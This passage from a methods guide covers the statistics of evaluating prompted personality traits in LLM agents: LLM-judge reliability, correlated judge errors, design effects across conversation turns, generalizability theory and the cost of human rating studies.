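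A reliability coefficient also depends on how much the texts differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 science answers against lists of required points. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so even a perfect judge would have scored only 0.523. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72 per cent, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were.

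A test that prompts only for extremely high or low levels of a trait can make its judges look more reliable than they would be for moderate personalities. Studies should therefore report the spread of the scores alongside reliability.

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that judges make independent errors. If they share a bias, averaging their scores makes the result more consistent but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose that 49 per cent of the variation in one judge's scores reflects the expressed trait, 20 per cent reflects a bias common to all the judges, and 31 per cent is that judge's own error. Any two judges then correlate at 0.49 + 0.20 = 0.69, and the formula still gives a reliability of 0.87 for the average of three judges.

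Using three judges instead of one raises the correlation with the true trait only from √0.49 = 0.70 to 0.79, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 0.84. Without the shared bias, the same reliabilities would imply correlations of 0.83 for one judge and 0.93 for three.

LLM judges do make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent judges is

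*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, this comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges couldn't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, and the first five already provided 90 per cent of what all nine did.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open models, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither experiment involved personality ratings, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

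The two formulas look alike but use different correlations. The Spearman-Brown formula uses the correlation between the judges' scores, which should be high. Kohli's formula uses the correlation between their errors, and when that is high, extra judges add little. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they make the same errors.

Human ratings provide a check on LLM judges. Contreras gave 25 models, with no prompted traits, a questionnaire about behaviour typical of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. One of its scales measured how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. Scores on that scale correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings of the models' replies, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras calls it suggestive. If it is real, a researcher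 using only LLM judges would have thought the questionnaire fairly accurate.

Some shared biases cancel out of the high-low gap. If judges rate all late segments half a point too low, *H* and *L* fall equally and the gap stays the same. But a bias that affects the groups differently changes the gap, as when judges notice liveliness more easily than reserve. The human sample should therefore include high, low and unprompted agents from every checkpoint, so that the researcher can also calculate the gap from people's ratings.

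### Why the conversation is the unit

Fifty conversations with ten rated replies each produce 500 ratings, but not 500 independent pieces of evidence. A joke in the third reply affects the user's next message and the tone of the fourth. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes the usual correction from survey research, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1),

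where *n* is the number of ratings per conversation and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same conversation. If ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 4.6, and the 500 ratings carry about as much information as 109 independent ones.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) shows how much treating turns as independent can change the results. In 202 conversations between people and language models, 81 links between turn-by-turn measurements and labels for manipulative behaviour seemed statistically significant under this assumption. After a correction for the dependence between turns, 34 of them (42 per cent) were no longer significant.

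Running totals were affected most, because each value contains all the previous ones. Their 11,639 measurements carried only about as much information as 435 independent ones. Ratings of an accumulated transcript overlap in a similar way, which is another reason to rate separate segments. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that the same kind of correction, applied to test questions that came in related groups, made standard errors up to three times as large.

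A simple solution is to calculate one change per conversation, the late rating minus the early one, and compare the average change in the high group with that in the low group. The difference between them is the change in the gap. Its standard error is

√(*s*²(high)/*n*(high) + *s*²(low)/*n*(low)),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes within a group and *n* is the number of conversations in it. If *s* is 0.9 points and each group has 50 conversations, the standard error is 0.18. The fall of 1.3 points in the worked example would then be unmistakable, but a fall of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

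For more complicated comparisons, Schessl resamples whole conversations and repeats the analysis many times to see how much the result varies. *GYROval* mentions a common minimum of about 50 groups for corrected standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer groups.

If all the high-extraversion agents have the same description, more conversations can't show whether another description of an extravert would work. Zhang and colleagues use the persona as their unit for this reason, since each persona appears in several conditions. A developer who plans to use only one description can treat conversations as the unit, but a claim about extraversion prompts in general requires several descriptions.

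### Dividing up the variation

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, is a method for estimating how much each part of a measurement contributes to the variation in scores. The agents are the objects of measurement, and the settings, turns and raters are called facets. A simplified version is

variation in scores = agents + settings + turns + raters + interactions + remainder.

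The agent term measures how much agents differ on average, which is what a personality test is meant to detect. The setting term measures how much all agents change together, for example if they are all quieter at a complaints desk. An interaction term measures how much the differences between agents depend on a facet, such as setting or turn. If the talkative and quiet advisers become hard to tell apart late in the conversation, that drift appears in the interaction between agents and turns, so a small effect of turns alone doesn't rule it out.

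If a developer wants one score per agent, the interactions count as error. Let *A* be the variance among agents, let *AS*, *AT* and *AR* be its interactions with settings, turns and raters, and let *E* be the remainder. With *s* settings, *t* turns and *r* raters, a simplified formula for reliability is

reliability = *A* / [*A* + *AS*/*s* + *AT*/*t* + *AR*/*r* + *E*/(*str*)].

As an invented example, suppose *A* is 0.60, *AS* is 0.30, *AT* and *AR* are each 0.10, and *E* is 0.40. One rating in one setting at one turn then has a reliability of 0.60 / 1.50 = 0.40. Adding two raters raises it to 0.51, while testing in two more settings with the original rater raises it to 0.58. The Spearman-Brown formula can't be used for this comparison because it doesn't distinguish between sources of error.

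For a test of persistence, the interactions with settings and turns are the main result and shouldn't be averaged out. The estimates are rough when a facet has only two or three members, as settings and checkpoints usually do.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to essay scoring. It estimates the components from 30 writers, two human raters and seven AI raters, and uses them to evaluate other possible designs. A researcher testing personality could do the same with a small pilot before deciding whether to add more judges, topics or conversations.

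*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes relative reliability, which concerns the differences between the things being measured, from absolute reliability, which also counts overall shifts between raters or prompts as error. If one judge scores every agent a point lower than another judge does, they agree perfectly on the differences between agents but not on any agent's score. Relative reliability is enough for measuring a gap between groups if the same judges rate every group. A rule such as "the adviser must score at least 4" needs absolute reliability.

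A study can estimate a facet's effect only if that facet varies. As Zhu points out, a researcher who uses one judge with one prompt cannot separate the judge's errors from real differences between texts. The researcher needs several judges, several wordings of the judge's instructions, or correct answers for comparison. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires alternative wordings to keep the same rubric, content and answer format. Otherwise, scores might vary because the wordings measure different things.

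### When a questionnaire is enough

A questionnaire is a good way to check that the model received and understood its prompt. If an agent told to be extremely talkative rates itself as quiet, either the software left out the description or the model misread it, and there is little point in rating conversations until the developer fixes the problem. Developers can also use a questionnaire to compare several wordings with little effort and rule out models that can't distinguish the target levels. A questionnaire may be enough on its own if the agents only have to answer questionnaires, as in some simulated surveys.

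Zhang and colleagues had models play 75 fictional characters and public figures whose traits website members had rated. The models' questionnaire answers correlated with those ratings at 0.95 when the prompt stated the traits outright, but at only about 0.30 when the models had to infer them from dialogue. A high score may therefore mainly reflect how clearly the prompt described the trait.

A developer needs free-form ratings to claim that users will notice a trait, that it carries over to other tasks, or that it lasts. With 50 conversations per group, testing one trait in one setting takes 150 conversations across high, low and unprompted agents. If three LLM judges each rate three segments per conversation, that makes 1,350 judgements. A second setting doubles both numbers. Testing all five traits takes 11 groups of agents (five high, five low and one unprompted), or 550 conversations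 and 4,950 judgements per setting.

Having people rate a sample need not be expensive. Contreras paid 151 people US$2.50 per session and collected 906 ratings, which comes to about 42 cents each if everyone took part once. Ten segments from each of the three groups at each of three checkpoints, with five raters per segment, would take 450 ratings and cost about $190 at that rate. The cost would probably be higher because a segment of conversation takes longer to read than a single reply.

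Five raters per segment are enough to compare groups but not to trust any one segment's score. In Contreras's experiment, single raters had reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.43. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging five raters would give reliabilities of 0.52 to 0.79.

Most developers can start with a smaller test. They could give the questionnaire first, then test a few agents prompted to be high or low in a trait. Each agent would discuss one topic that invites personality and one practical topic, at the first and last checkpoints. If readers can't tell the high agents from the low ones even at the first checkpoint, the developer should change the prompt or the model before measuring drift.
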